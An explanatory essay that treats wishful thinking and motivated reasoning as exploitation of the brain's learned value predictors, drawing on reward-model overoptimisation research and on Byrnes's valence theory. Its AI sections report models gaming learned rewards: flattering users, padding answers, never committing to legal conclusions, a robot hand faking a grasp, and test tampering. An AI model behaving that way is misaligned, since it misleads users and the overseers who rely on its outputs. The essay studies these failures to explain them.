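# Wishful thinking and motivated reasoning as exploitation of the brain's own value predictors

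## What is a learned evaluator, and what does it mean to exploit one?

Wishful thinking, motivated reasoning and self-deception are ways in which what people want affects what they believe. Psychologists and economists usually explain them by the comfort a welcome belief gives, or by how people look for and weigh evidence. Research on learning in animals and machines suggests another possible explanation. A brain learns to predict how good or bad things will be, and uses those predictions to choose actions and, on some accounts, thoughts. Some predictions are wrong, so a process that keeps choosing whatever has the highest prediction will tend to pick options whose value it overestimates. Engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) often encounter this failure and have measured it. Whether fantasy and motivated belief are the human version of it is an open question.

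Take a person who has overspent and leaves a letter from the bank unopened. Olafsson and Pagel measured this habit in *The Ostrich in Us*, with bank records that included each person's logins. People looked at their accounts more when they held more cash and when income arrived. Their attention dropped at the point where the balance went from positive to negative, and it dropped further as the overdraft grew. The logins came from an Icelandic service that people use to check their accounts and not to make payments, as the two economists explain in the World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect'* (2018), so a login there means a look. Not looking seems to go with worse control of money. In an ongoing study, Howard and Lukas found that the discretionary spending of people who check regularly varies about 60 to 70% less than that of people who rarely check. (People with erratic spending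 may also be the ones who would rather not look, so the direction of cause is unclear.)

In the AI case, developers want a language model, a program that writes text, to give answers that people like. They collect human judgments of answers, train a second program to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to score well with the second program. People tend to like being agreed with, so the second program learns to give agreement higher scores, and the language model ends up confirming users' mistaken beliefs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, treats this flattery as one of the main ways in which models get high scores without doing their task well.

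### Rewards, predictions and dopamine

A learned evaluator is any system that has learned, from experience or labels, to predict how good something is. The second program above is one. Its output is a prediction, so it can be wrong.

The idea is clearest in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by trial and error. An agent's policy produces its actions or outputs, and some outcomes bring a reward, such as food for a rat or points for a program. Rewards often come long after the actions that led to them, so many agents also learn a value function, or critic. This is a learned evaluator inside the agent that predicts the future reward from a situation, action or plan, giving less weight to later rewards.

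The critic learns from its prediction error, the gap between predicted and actual reward. In the form that *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives, the error at time t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

where r is the reward that arrives now, V is the critic's prediction and γ is a number between zero and one that discounts the future. Suppose the prediction stands at 5, no reward arrives, and good news lifts the next prediction to 8. With γ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 7.2 − 5, or 2.2, and the critic raises its estimate of the situation that came before the news. If the news then turns out to be false, later errors are negative and pull the estimates down again. That correction needs an actual outcome. An option that nobody tries yields no reward to compare with the prediction, and a mistake about it can stay in place for a long time.

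*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how neuroscientists came to interpret dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, as this signal. Leon Kamin had shown that a rat which already expects an outcome from one cue learns little about a second cue presented with the first. Learning therefore depends on surprise, not just pairing. Psychologists put this into equations, and in the 1980s the computer scientists Sutton and Barto extended the equations to predictions that change from moment to moment. In the mid-1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared the resulting error term with recordings from dopamine neurons in macaques. Between 55 and 80% of these neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, kept their usual rate when a fully expected reward came, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. *Dopamine,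 uncertainty and TD learning* describes how, with training, the response moves from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it. Later experimenters tested whether the dopamine signal causes learning. When they stimulated dopamine neurons in rats, the animals learned about a cue that Kamin's effect would otherwise have blocked.

Dopamine activity is a good but partial match for prediction errors. Dopamine neurons differ by where they project, and the activity of many does not resemble a prediction error at all. Dopamine release also ramps up as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, which is inconsistent with the simplest model. Dudhabhate and Costa find the best fit in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum. None of this shows that the brain selects thoughts by predicted value. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes that further claim in the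 introduction to his *Valence series*, where "valence" is the brain signal that makes a thought appealing or aversive and so helps determine whether it stays.

A reward model is another kind of learned evaluator. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this method fixes only the differences between scores, so a score has no absolute meaning. The trained reward model then supplies the reward for the policy. Real rewards correct a critic as the agent acts, though an agent can still exploit its own critic. A reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains gets no such correction, because its score is the reward. This difference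 matters for any comparison with brains.

### How a policy exploits a reward model

The most common example is length. Human raters find complicated answers hard to judge, and long answers look thorough, so raters score them higher on average. A reward model trained on these ratings will score answers partly on their length. This may do little harm on the training answers, since the longer ones often were better.

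Once the policy starts training, it writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the procedure reinforces both kinds because it uses only the score. Padding is easier to produce than insight, so after many rounds the answers are longer than nearly anything in the reward model's training data. At those lengths the old link between length and quality no longer holds, and the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models generalise poorly to inputs unlike those they trained on.

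In these steps, selection on a flawed score is enough to produce exploitation, even if the policy has no concept of the reward model and no intention to fool it.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that, after training, gave wordier answers with more citations and jargon, and never committed to a conclusion. The paper also offers a proof that never committing is the optimal policy if a score rests on surface features and doesn't penalize abstaining. The diagnostic score that the researchers had designed to catch the problem also improved, so it failed to detect it.

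Exploiting an evaluator means selecting options because it scores them too high, and thereby getting less of what it learned to predict. The second half of this definition matters a lot, as some arithmetic shows.

### When error is harmless

Suppose an evaluator scores each option with some error, so that score = true value + error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then picks the highest-scoring of n options. AI researchers call this best-of-n sampling and use it as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning.

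The best of 10 options scores about 2.18 on average, and the best of 1,000 scores about 4.58. Half of each score is error, so the options' true values are about 1.09 and 2.29. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula that explains the even split. A high score divides between true value and error in proportion to their variances (the squares of their standard deviations), so when the variances are equal, each makes up half. If the error's standard deviation is 2 and the true value's is 1, the variances are 4 and 1, and true value makes up only a fifth of the score.

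| Options | Standard deviation of error | Score of the best | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

On average, a chooser who trusts the score will be disappointed, and more so the more options there were. Yet a wider search still finds a better option, even when most of the score is error, though a perfect evaluator would do better (1.54 from 10 options and 3.24 from 1,000). Someone who takes the best-looking of ten jobs and finds it less good than it looked has not necessarily fooled herself, and may have chosen as well as anyone could.

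So disappointment alone is weak evidence of exploitation. The true value has to suffer, and in this model it never does.

### When the true score falls

This does happen with actual reward models. Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve, and their paper remains the starting point for later work. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to make 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers and held back a tenth for validation. On the rest they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

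To say how far optimisation had gone they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of outputs has moved away from that of the starting policy. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.4 for 10 options and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing d for its square root and R for the gold score, with the starting policy at zero, they found:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
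- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is the initial gain from optimisation and β is the rate at which that gain decays. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level of zero at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once the gold score falls below zero, the optimised policy is worse than the unoptimised one, even though the proxy score has kept rising throughout.

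Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β. Training the proxies on more data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance, so a stronger searcher did not by itself exploit the proxy more. That last result rests on only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn against applying it to systems that can deliberately manipulate their evaluator.

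The experiment uses the gold model as a stand-in for people, so it leaves out cases where people's own judgments don't match what they want. In an earlier project, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it.

In the arithmetic above, random noise in the proxy slowed the rise in the true score but never reversed it. Gao and colleagues think that noise also slows the gain here, but that the true score falls because of outputs unlike the proxy's training data, where the proxy's errors are no longer random noise around the truth. They call this second effect extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

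*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that error can remove the gain from selection altogether if it has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors get rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus error. If both follow a standard normal distribution, the likeliest way to score 10 is 5 from each, because two fairly unusual values are far more probable than one extreme value. Selecting for a high score therefore also selects for true value. If the error instead follows a power law, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x, it is above 10 once in 1,000 options, while error and true value are both above 5 only about twice in a billion. Nearly every option that scores above 10 therefore does so because of error, and its true value is ordinary. Moderate selection can still help, but the paper proves that when heavy-tailed error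 is independent of true value, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the selected options returns to the overall average as the threshold rises.

Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. This safeguard fails when the evaluator's error is heavy-tailed, because a policy can very rarely produce an extremely overrated output and so raise its average score by any amount while barely increasing the KL divergence. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty lets true value rise without limit.

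The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, looked consistent with light tails. They could not search all possible texts, so an extreme error might still exist somewhere, but heavy tails probably don't explain what Gao and colleagues saw. A more likely explanation is that error and true value depend on each other. In one example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the evaluator is exact for very good and very bad options and errs, without bias, only on middling ones, whose true value lies between −1 and 1. High scores then come almost entirely from middling options that the evaluator overrates. The paper gives the limiting true value as 0, but direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middling range. Either way, the gain stops, even though the errors have no heavy tail and no average bias. I think this is the most instructive case for human beliefs,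 because a mind that is accurate about what it knows well and hazy about the rest makes errors in the same pattern.

An evaluator's errors are widest for the options it has little information on, so those options get more than their share of the top scores unless the evaluator marks them down.

### What later work adds

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the learned reward may keep increasing while true preference levels off or declines. It advises developers to check the finished system against fresh human judgments and adversarial prompts.

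The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits those methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels helps, up to a point. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites later work in which retraining did slow the decline, though the gains shrank each round. It also cites work in which reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often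 reversed once a policy was optimised against them. An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it remains under optimisation.

The amount of data also limits the achievable gain. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that this gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence allowed to the policy or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence exceeds that logarithm, further optimisation has no more information to use. They tested how the gain depends on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxies. Across that range, a 500-fold increase in data raises the square root of the logarithm by only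 about 40%.

On this evidence, scores rise faster than true value under heavy optimisation, and with the learned reward models in these experiments, true value often peaks and then drops. Wang and colleagues go further and call the eventual fall in quality a "structural guarantee", which is too strong. In the example with two normal distributions, true value rises for ever, and Kwa and colleagues prove the same for a wider class of errors.

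### A test for exploitation

Four conditions together separate exploitation from ordinary error and ordinary disappointment:

1. There is a learned evaluator.
2. A search selects options on the evaluator's output.
3. The search lands where that output is too high.
4. The result is worse, by the measure the evaluator learned to predict, than a weaker search or none would have given.

The padded answers of an over-optimised language model meet all four conditions. The best of 1,000 noisy options meets the first three but not the fourth. A program that passes a software test by tampering with the test fails the first, because the test is a fixed rule rather than a learned one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the mechanisms grouped under "reward hacking", which include exploiting learned rewards, visible test cases and the computing environment.

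The unopened bank letter is harder to classify. Suppose a person puts the letter in a drawer because her brain predicts that reading it will hurt. If the prediction is only about how she will feel over the next few minutes, it may be accurate. In that case no option is overrated, so there is no exploitation, whatever the overdraft costs her later. But if her brain is predicting her longer-term welfare, it overrates putting the letter away, and this may count as exploitation. Classifying any human example therefore requires some account of what the evaluator learned to predict, which is far easier to give for a reward model than for a brain.

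The everyday terms divide cases differently from this test. Wishful thinking, which experimenters also call desirability bias, is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, as when she thinks the account is probably still in credit. Motivated reasoning is gathering, recalling or weighing evidence in a way that favours a wanted conclusion. For example, she remembers the refund that is due and forgets the car repair. Self-deception is coming to hold a welcome belief, or acting to keep it, against evidence that one has or could easily get, such as the letter in the drawer.

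Wishful thinking, motivated reasoning and self-deception can occur together, but they are distinct. Wishful thinking may involve no reasoning at all. Motivated reasoning can reach a true conclusion, as when someone persuades herself that her bank account is in credit and it is. Self-deception requires available evidence, so a hopeful guess about next year's weather does not qualify. All three terms describe how a belief relates to a desire and to the evidence, whereas exploitation is a claim about the underlying mechanism. A person may hold a comforting belief without any exploitation, because the comfort outweighs the drawbacks for her and her value predictions are all accurate. An evaluator can also mislead her without changing any belief, as when a daydream about being rich feels better than doing the accounts.

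## Does the brain choose thoughts by how good they feel?

A daydream about being rich can count as exploitation only if something in the brain selects thoughts by their predicted value. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Steven Byrnes says valence does this. A world-model, the part of the brain that holds what a person knows, generates thoughts, and valence determines whether the brain keeps or discards them. Suppose someone thinks of opening the window. If the thought has positive valence, it stays and gets stronger, and she may open the window. If the valence is negative, her brain drops the thought and generates another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this with a bacterium that keeps swimming if its direction is good and otherwise tumbles and swims off in a random new direction.

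Valence belongs to thoughts rather than actions. Going to the gym may appeal to someone when she thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and put her off when she thinks of the noise and the smell. Whether she goes depends partly on which thought comes to mind and stays there.

Valence also differs from pleasure. Climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater isn't enjoyable, but the thought of fetching it has positive valence because it includes being warm afterwards. So in this model, the brain chooses thoughts by how appealing they are, which often but not always matches how good they feel.

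Valence comes partly from innate circuits, which make it negative in response to pain and positive when a hungry person eats. The rest comes from a learned evaluator, which forecasts what will follow. For example, a hungry person finds the walk to the sweet shop appealing because they expect sweets at the end of it. Exploitation could only happen in the learned part.

In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes explains that the world-model learns beliefs by predicting what the senses will register next and correcting itself when the prediction fails. Reward plays no part in that correction. A person who hopes that her wallet is full will believe it is empty once she opens it and sees no cash. If reward trained beliefs directly, people might spend all day opening their wallets and expecting cash each time. They don't, so something must protect beliefs from the influence of desire.

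### A loophole for desire

The protection is incomplete because the world-model learns from the data that reach it, and people's choices affect which data do. Byrnes imagines someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. This person can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories, and avoid thinking about how he found them. His world-model then learns from these stories in the ordinary way, and he ends up with a sincere belief. This can happen even if every story is true and he reads each one correctly.

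People often avoid good arguments against their beliefs without deliberately deciding to. Over the years, they have learned that taking such an argument seriously sometimes makes them doubt the belief. Doubt can be unpleasant, because friends may disapprove or many other beliefs may need rethinking. Since people are good at planning ahead, an argument that might cause doubt starts to feel unpleasant too. They never read it, even though they may sincerely wish they were the kind of person who would.

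The same thing can happen without any reading, because people also choose what to think about. Byrnes's first example is a man who wants to open a coconut and doesn't know how. He holds on to the end of the plan, "and then the coconut is open", and looks for a beginning that would make the whole plan plausible. Byrnes assumes the valences of a thought's parts add up. If the open coconut contributes +5 and a clumsy first idea contributes −1, the whole thought is at +4, so he keeps searching. He still discards the clumsy idea, because Byrnes thinks the brain can replace the bad part of a thought while keeping the good part. His world-model, which includes what he knows about coconuts, rules out plans that wouldn't work.

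In the second example, someone has designed a widget and tries to work out how it might fail. The fixed end of the thought is "and then the widget will fail", which is worth −5 because a flaw would be embarrassing and a lot of work to fix. Even a clever insight worth +1 leaves the thought at −4. She will tend to avoid starting, or to stop at the first excuse. This is why organisations often give the job of finding flaws to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail and so enjoy the search.

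The effect on belief can be large even if she judges each reason fairly. Suppose each hour of thought turns up one good reason for whichever side she is considering, and she spends nine hours on how the widget will work and one on how it will fail. She then has nine reasons for confidence and one against, and she can't tell from memory that the count reflects how she spent her time rather than how good the widget is. Seth Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, adds that bias enters at several stages of thinking and compounds, so experiments tend to understate it. If each of five stages favoured the welcome side by only 1.2 to 1, the combined bias would be about 2.5 to 1. This calculation assumes that no later stage corrects an earlier one, and Herd expects the bias to matter most where there is little direct evidence to correct it.

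It may not be obvious what a person wants. Byrnes gives the example of small children who make a show of failing at something easy because an adult has told them to do it without help. They want to fail, so they put their effort into failing. Worry is harder for the model to explain, since an anxious parent keeps imagining disasters that are not at all appealing. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which valence does not control.

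Byrnes also offers an explanation for why people are often realistic. Hardly anyone fools herself about whether she packed an umbrella, because she gets wet if she is wrong, and after this happens enough times, the thought of checking becomes appealing. A mistaken political view has almost no consequences for the person who holds it, so she has little to learn from. But this also suggests that much political bias isn't exploitation, because if reading agreeable news feels good and has no bad consequences for the reader, her brain is correct to predict that.

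Valence can also affect belief by a second route, which needs no loophole. Byrnes thinks that valence is also an input to the world-model, like sight or hunger, and that the brain uses it when it groups things into concepts. A "pest" is an animal people dislike, and nobody minds that dislike is part of the concept. But speakers may not notice that their likes and dislikes also shape what they call a "religion" or a "cult". Someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology will tend to feel that Scientology isn't really a religion, even if she has read widely and fairly about it, so more balanced reading would not fix this kind of error.

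### Why people still see lions

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander came to a similar view from a different puzzle. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022), he considers someone who travels to lion country and is mauled. Ordinary reinforcement learning should make his brain less inclined to plan such trips. Now suppose he only sees a lion, but has to run and has his day ruined. If reward trained his visual cortex in the same way, it would learn to stop recognising lions, and a lion would soon eat him. Alexander concludes that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose behaviour, but not the parts that work out what is there.

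Some activities fall between perception and behaviour. Someone who notices a yellowish blob at the edge of his vision has to turn his head to find out what it is. Turning the head is a behaviour, and it may well end in a fright, yet most people would do it. Many people who suspect they are behind on their taxes, however, will not open the program that would let them check. Alexander suggests, in what he calls speculation, that taxes and politics are such novel subjects that the brain handles them with a mixture of machinery, some of which learns from reward. It can't all learn that way, or people could train themselves to believe their taxes were done and no letter would ever change their minds. But 5% of it learning from reward could be enough to teach them not to check.

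In Byrnes's loophole, desire selects the data, and the world-model then learns from them properly. Alexander thinks reward may also train the learning itself, including how far a person changes her mind after an unwelcome fact. An experiment could test this disagreement by having two people with opposite wishes study the same evidence with equal care. Of the two mechanisms, only Alexander's could then make their beliefs diverge. But it is difficult to control what people attend to in their own heads, so even in a careful experiment desire might still select some of the data.

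Alexander's readers objected, and he published their best replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One reader, Fox, argued that the lion puzzle rests on a mistake about reinforcement learning. A learner compares the actions available in its actual situation. When there is a lion, running away beats staying, so a visual system that detects the lion earns more reward than one that doesn't. If, to use made-up numbers, a lion is present one time in 20, and the penalty is 10 points of fright for seeing it and 1,000 points for failing to see it, then the average penalty is 0.5 points for looking and 50 for not looking. On this view, reward would teach people to see accurately.

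Alexander replied by imagining that he buys Bitcoin, checks the price every day and never sells. A green arrow makes him feel clever and a red one makes him feel stupid, and nothing later punishes him for misreading the arrow. Yet he never starts to see red arrows as green. He adds that people often fail to resist brownies for the sake of their long-term interests, yet they recognise lions every time. He allows that reward might shape the broad principles of vision, so that no single misreading could develop without damaging the rest. Even so, the Bitcoin case is good evidence that something other than eventual reward keeps perception accurate, and Byrnes's separate training signal for beliefs would explain it.

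Another commenter proposed that noticing frightening things has its own reward signal. Part of the visual system may get a burst of dopamine when something scary or exciting appears, so spotting a lion is rewarded there. In this proposal, the decision to open an email depends on other areas, which respond to how well life is going in general. If this is right, whether people look at bad news depends on how it arrives, so they will turn towards a noise in the bushes but leave a worrying email unopened. The commenter was unsure of the details, and other readers disputed them.

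Gabriel, who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, gave the reply most relevant to exploitation. He thinks the brain learns to predict how good or bad things will be, like someone mapping hills and valleys, and then moves uphill from wherever it is, rather than simply repeating what went well. On this view, the brain remembers terrible events at least as well as pleasant ones because both belong on the map. He suggests that which thoughts reach attention depends on their probability of being right multiplied by their value if right.

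This rule is sensible if the probabilities are accurate, since it is just expected value, but it goes wrong when they are vague. For example, a business idea that would be worth 1,000 and has one chance in 1,000 of working has a true expected value of 1. If its owner guesses the chance at 5%, the idea scores 50 and beats a dull job worth 20 for certain. Someone with many such ideas will mostly think about those whose chances she has overestimated, and if she gives up the job for one, she will be worse off on average than if she had never looked for ideas. That would meet all four conditions for exploitation. As Gabriel says, abstract questions seldom give clear feedback on probabilities, so her guess is unlikely to be corrected. He sketched experiments to test his account but reported no results.

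In Fox's view, people instead leave the tax letter unopened because they hate opening such letters so much that leaving them sealed is the better choice by the brain's own reward, and the fault is in that reward. They probably also underestimate how likely bad news is and how serious it would be. As with the unopened bank letter, only this underestimate could count as exploitation.

### Does a bad prospect stop a line of thought?

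Byrnes writes that it should seem almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. If someone does a horrible chore, some aspect of it, perhaps getting it over with, must have appealed to her, so no choice she makes can count against the model. Evidence can test the more specific claims that a bad prospect makes the brain abandon a line of thought and that value affects which thoughts come up at all. Experiments support both to some extent, at least for thoughts about what to do. It remains conjecture that a single signal does all of this, and does it for factual thoughts as well as plans. Byrnes says he is leaving out many complications.

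The best evidence for the first claim comes from *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012). People used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen, and each move won or lost a fixed number of points. After learning the layout, they had to find the best sequence of two to eight moves from a random starting box. On half the trials they had to commit to the whole sequence before seeing any result, so they had to work it out in their heads. The biggest win was 140 points, and the biggest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group.

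Huys and colleagues suspected that people "prune", meaning that they stop thinking about a sequence as soon as they come to a large loss. Pruning did no harm in the group that faced losses of 140, because there was always an equally good sequence without a large loss. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes led through a large loss to a larger win, so anyone who pruned would miss it.

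To separate pruning from a general failure to look ahead, they compared mathematical models of the choices. In the simplest, people consider every sequence to the end. In the next, they may stop thinking at any step with probability γ, so that

value of a move = points now + (1 − γ) × value of the best next move

The pruning model gives γ, the probability that a player stops thinking ahead, one value after a large loss and another after any other move. Suppose that one path loses 70 points and then wins 140, while another wins 20 twice. The risky path is better, with a total of 70 points against 40. If γ is 0.2 throughout, the player values the risky path at −70 + 0.8 × 140, or 42, and the safe one at 36, so she still chooses correctly. If γ rises to 0.5 after the large loss, the risky path's value falls to 0 and she takes the safe one, because half the time she stops before considering the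 140-point win, not because she misjudges how much it is worth.

The model without any stopping predicted 77% of the choices. The best model, which included pruning, predicted 91% and was still the best after a penalty for its extra complexity. Letting the three groups differ did not improve the fit, so people seem to have pruned about as much when it lost them points as when it didn't. This is why Huys and colleagues regard pruning as a reflex rather than a clever way to save effort. People could sometimes override it, though. In short sequences they would accept an early loss to reach a later reward, but they failed to do so when the same stretch came at the end of a longer sequence.

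This is close to what Byrnes describes, since a bad element in a thought ends the thought. But when people pruned, they lost points by never considering good options, not by choosing overrated ones, so this isn't exploitation.

Another result from the experiment comes closer. From one box, people could move to a neighbouring box that lost them 20 points but usually led on to the 140-point win. With at least two moves left, this was the right choice, and they made it 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could not reach the big win, and the other key would have gained them 20 points, but they still moved to that box on about 40% of these trials. The best model could fit this only by including a learned value for each box that did not depend on how many moves remained. Here a learned evaluator overrates an option and people choose it, leaving them 40 points worse off than if they had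 pressed the other key. It is less clear whether they did worse than they would have with no evaluator, because choosing at random would have sent them there half the time.

Pruning has replicated better than this learned attraction. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, gave the task to 30 people with depression who were not taking medication and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned, and the best model included both pruning and unequal weighting of wins and losses, so a plain dislike of losses doesn't explain the result. The model left out the learned attraction, which improved the predictions too little to justify the added complexity. The large loss in this version was 140 points, a level at which pruning had not lowered people's scores in the original, so the replication doesn't provide further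 evidence that people prune when doing so lowers their scores.

The study tested for a link with mood. In 2012 Huys and colleagues found that pruning varied with mild mood problems in healthy people, and they expected depressed people to prune less and so dwell more on bad outcomes. Faulkner and colleagues found no difference between the groups and no relation to symptoms. They also point out that pruning can be a rational use of limited mental effort. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, which is more than anyone can consider.

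### Which thoughts come up in the first place

A thought has to occur to someone before she can discard it. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis and colleagues point out that when people decide what to do, the options that occur to them already seem more or less attractive, perhaps because of past rewards. People don't start with a neutral list of everything they could do, which would include standing on their heads. Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, objected that this describes what options are without explaining how the mind produces them, and he wanted a computational model that experiments could test.

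Morris, Phillips, Huang and Cushman (2021) propose that people first think of a few actions that have generally worked well in the past, even if that past success is irrelevant to the question at hand. They then compare those few more carefully and choose the one that suits the situation. If a good option doesn't come to mind in the first step, the careful comparison can't recover it. Their work is about choosing actions, so it is a further assumption that comforting explanations come to mind before painful ones for the same reason.

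Value may also influence thought less directly. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) argues that people often use value to choose a mental shortcut and then let the shortcut choose the option. Pruning could be one such shortcut. The brain may have learned that stopping at large losses usually saves effort without making choices much worse, and may then apply the rule without evaluating each thought. A person would then behave much as in Byrnes's model, but not because the thought was unpleasant.

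Brain scans of people imagining or remembering rewards can't easily decide between these accounts. Byrnes distinguishes the valence of a thought from any valence that the thought is about. For example, someone who imagines being furious is at most slightly angry while imagining it. Activity in reward areas during a daydream could likewise mean that the daydream is appealing and will therefore continue, or only that the brain is representing how pleasant the imagined event would be. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would need to test whether the activity predicts how long the thought lasts.

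Feelings themselves may not reinforce thoughts. *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, a doctoral dissertation from Duke University, reports initial evidence from conditioning experiments that how good something feels reflects its value relative to a reference point rather than its power to reinforce behaviour. This fits Byrnes's distinction between valence and pleasure, but it would make people's reports of their feelings a poor guide to which thoughts their brains will keep.

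Some psychologists have measured the choice of pleasant and unpleasant thoughts more directly, by giving people short scenes with three possible endings to choose from. In one, a person walking to the office finds a $10 bill, trips, or sees a coffee shop. People with more depressive symptoms chose fewer of the happy endings, with a correlation of about −0.3. So did people who agreed with statements such as "Disasters often follow good fortune". People picked happy endings slightly less often in scenes about themselves (24.0%) than in scenes about a stranger (25.5%), the opposite of what we would expect if wishes guided the choice. But in an older test, in which people build sentences out of scrambled words, healthy people tend to produce more positive sentences about themselves.

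In a later version of the scenes, the happy ending was usually also the only correct one. In one scene, one guest brings five cupcakes to a party and another brings six, and the host finds 11 beautiful cupcakes, 10 in her least favourite flavour, or six. People who distrusted happiness still chose the happy endings less often, with a correlation of −0.23. Perhaps a gloomy ending appealed to them enough that they chose it even though the sum was wrong. But careless participants would also get more of the sums wrong, and if they also answered the questionnaire at random, that alone could produce a weak correlation. The experimenters supplied the endings in all these scenes, so the results concern which thoughts people accept, not which ones would have occurred to them unprompted.

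## Why do unwelcome thoughts persist?

If the brain drops thoughts that it finds unappealing, worry, rumination and intrusive thoughts should be rare. Worry is repeated thinking about what might go wrong. Rumination dwells on past events or on one's own faults, and an intrusive thought comes to mind unbidden and unwanted. None of them is rare. The psychologist Paul Sharp, in *What if your worry problem is really a planning problem?*, describes generalised anxiety disorder, which involves chronic and intense worry, as one of the most frequently diagnosed mental health problems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, asked 120 adults for 20 feared events each. Of the 61 people whom they then trained to suppress those fears, 23 had anxiety scores high enough for clinical concern and 11 probably had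 post-traumatic stress disorder. (Volunteers in a pandemic are not a fair sample of the population, so these aren't general rates.)

A parent whose child is late home would much rather not imagine an accident, yet she imagines one, then an arrest, then a murder. Byrnes uses this case in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* and accepts that it is a counterexample to his claim that an appealing goal is what keeps a search going. The claim would imply that the parent secretly wants her child to be in danger. He thinks this is occasionally true, for instance when a parent argued against the outing and half wants to be proved right, but that usually the parent just wants her child to be safe.

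### Attention as a constraint

Byrnes argues that unwelcome thoughts can persist because valence doesn't control all attention. He calls attention voluntary when valence directs it and involuntary when anything else does. His example of involuntary attention is a badly itching arm. He thinks the signal travels from the nerves to the brainstem, which then acts directly on the pathways that control attention, so the reward system need not be involved. While the itch lasts, nearly every thought a person can have is about it. The brain still drops the unpleasant thought, but the replacement is about the itch too. If only one thought is possible, the brain drops it and then finds it again.

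Anxiety, like an itch, may limit which thoughts the parent can have next. Suppose there are normally 1,000 such thoughts, of which 990 are harmless and 10 concern her anxious feeling and its possible causes. When she drops a thought, a harmless one would normally replace it 99% of the time. If anxiety restricts her to the 10, each thought she drops is replaced by another of them, however much she dislikes them all.

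This explanation predicts that calming her body would let her think about other things even while the child is still out, and that she will worry whether or not worrying helps her. Her report that she can't help worrying is weak evidence for this explanation, because people can be drawn to a thought and wish they weren't. Byrnes counts such cases as voluntary because valence still drives them.

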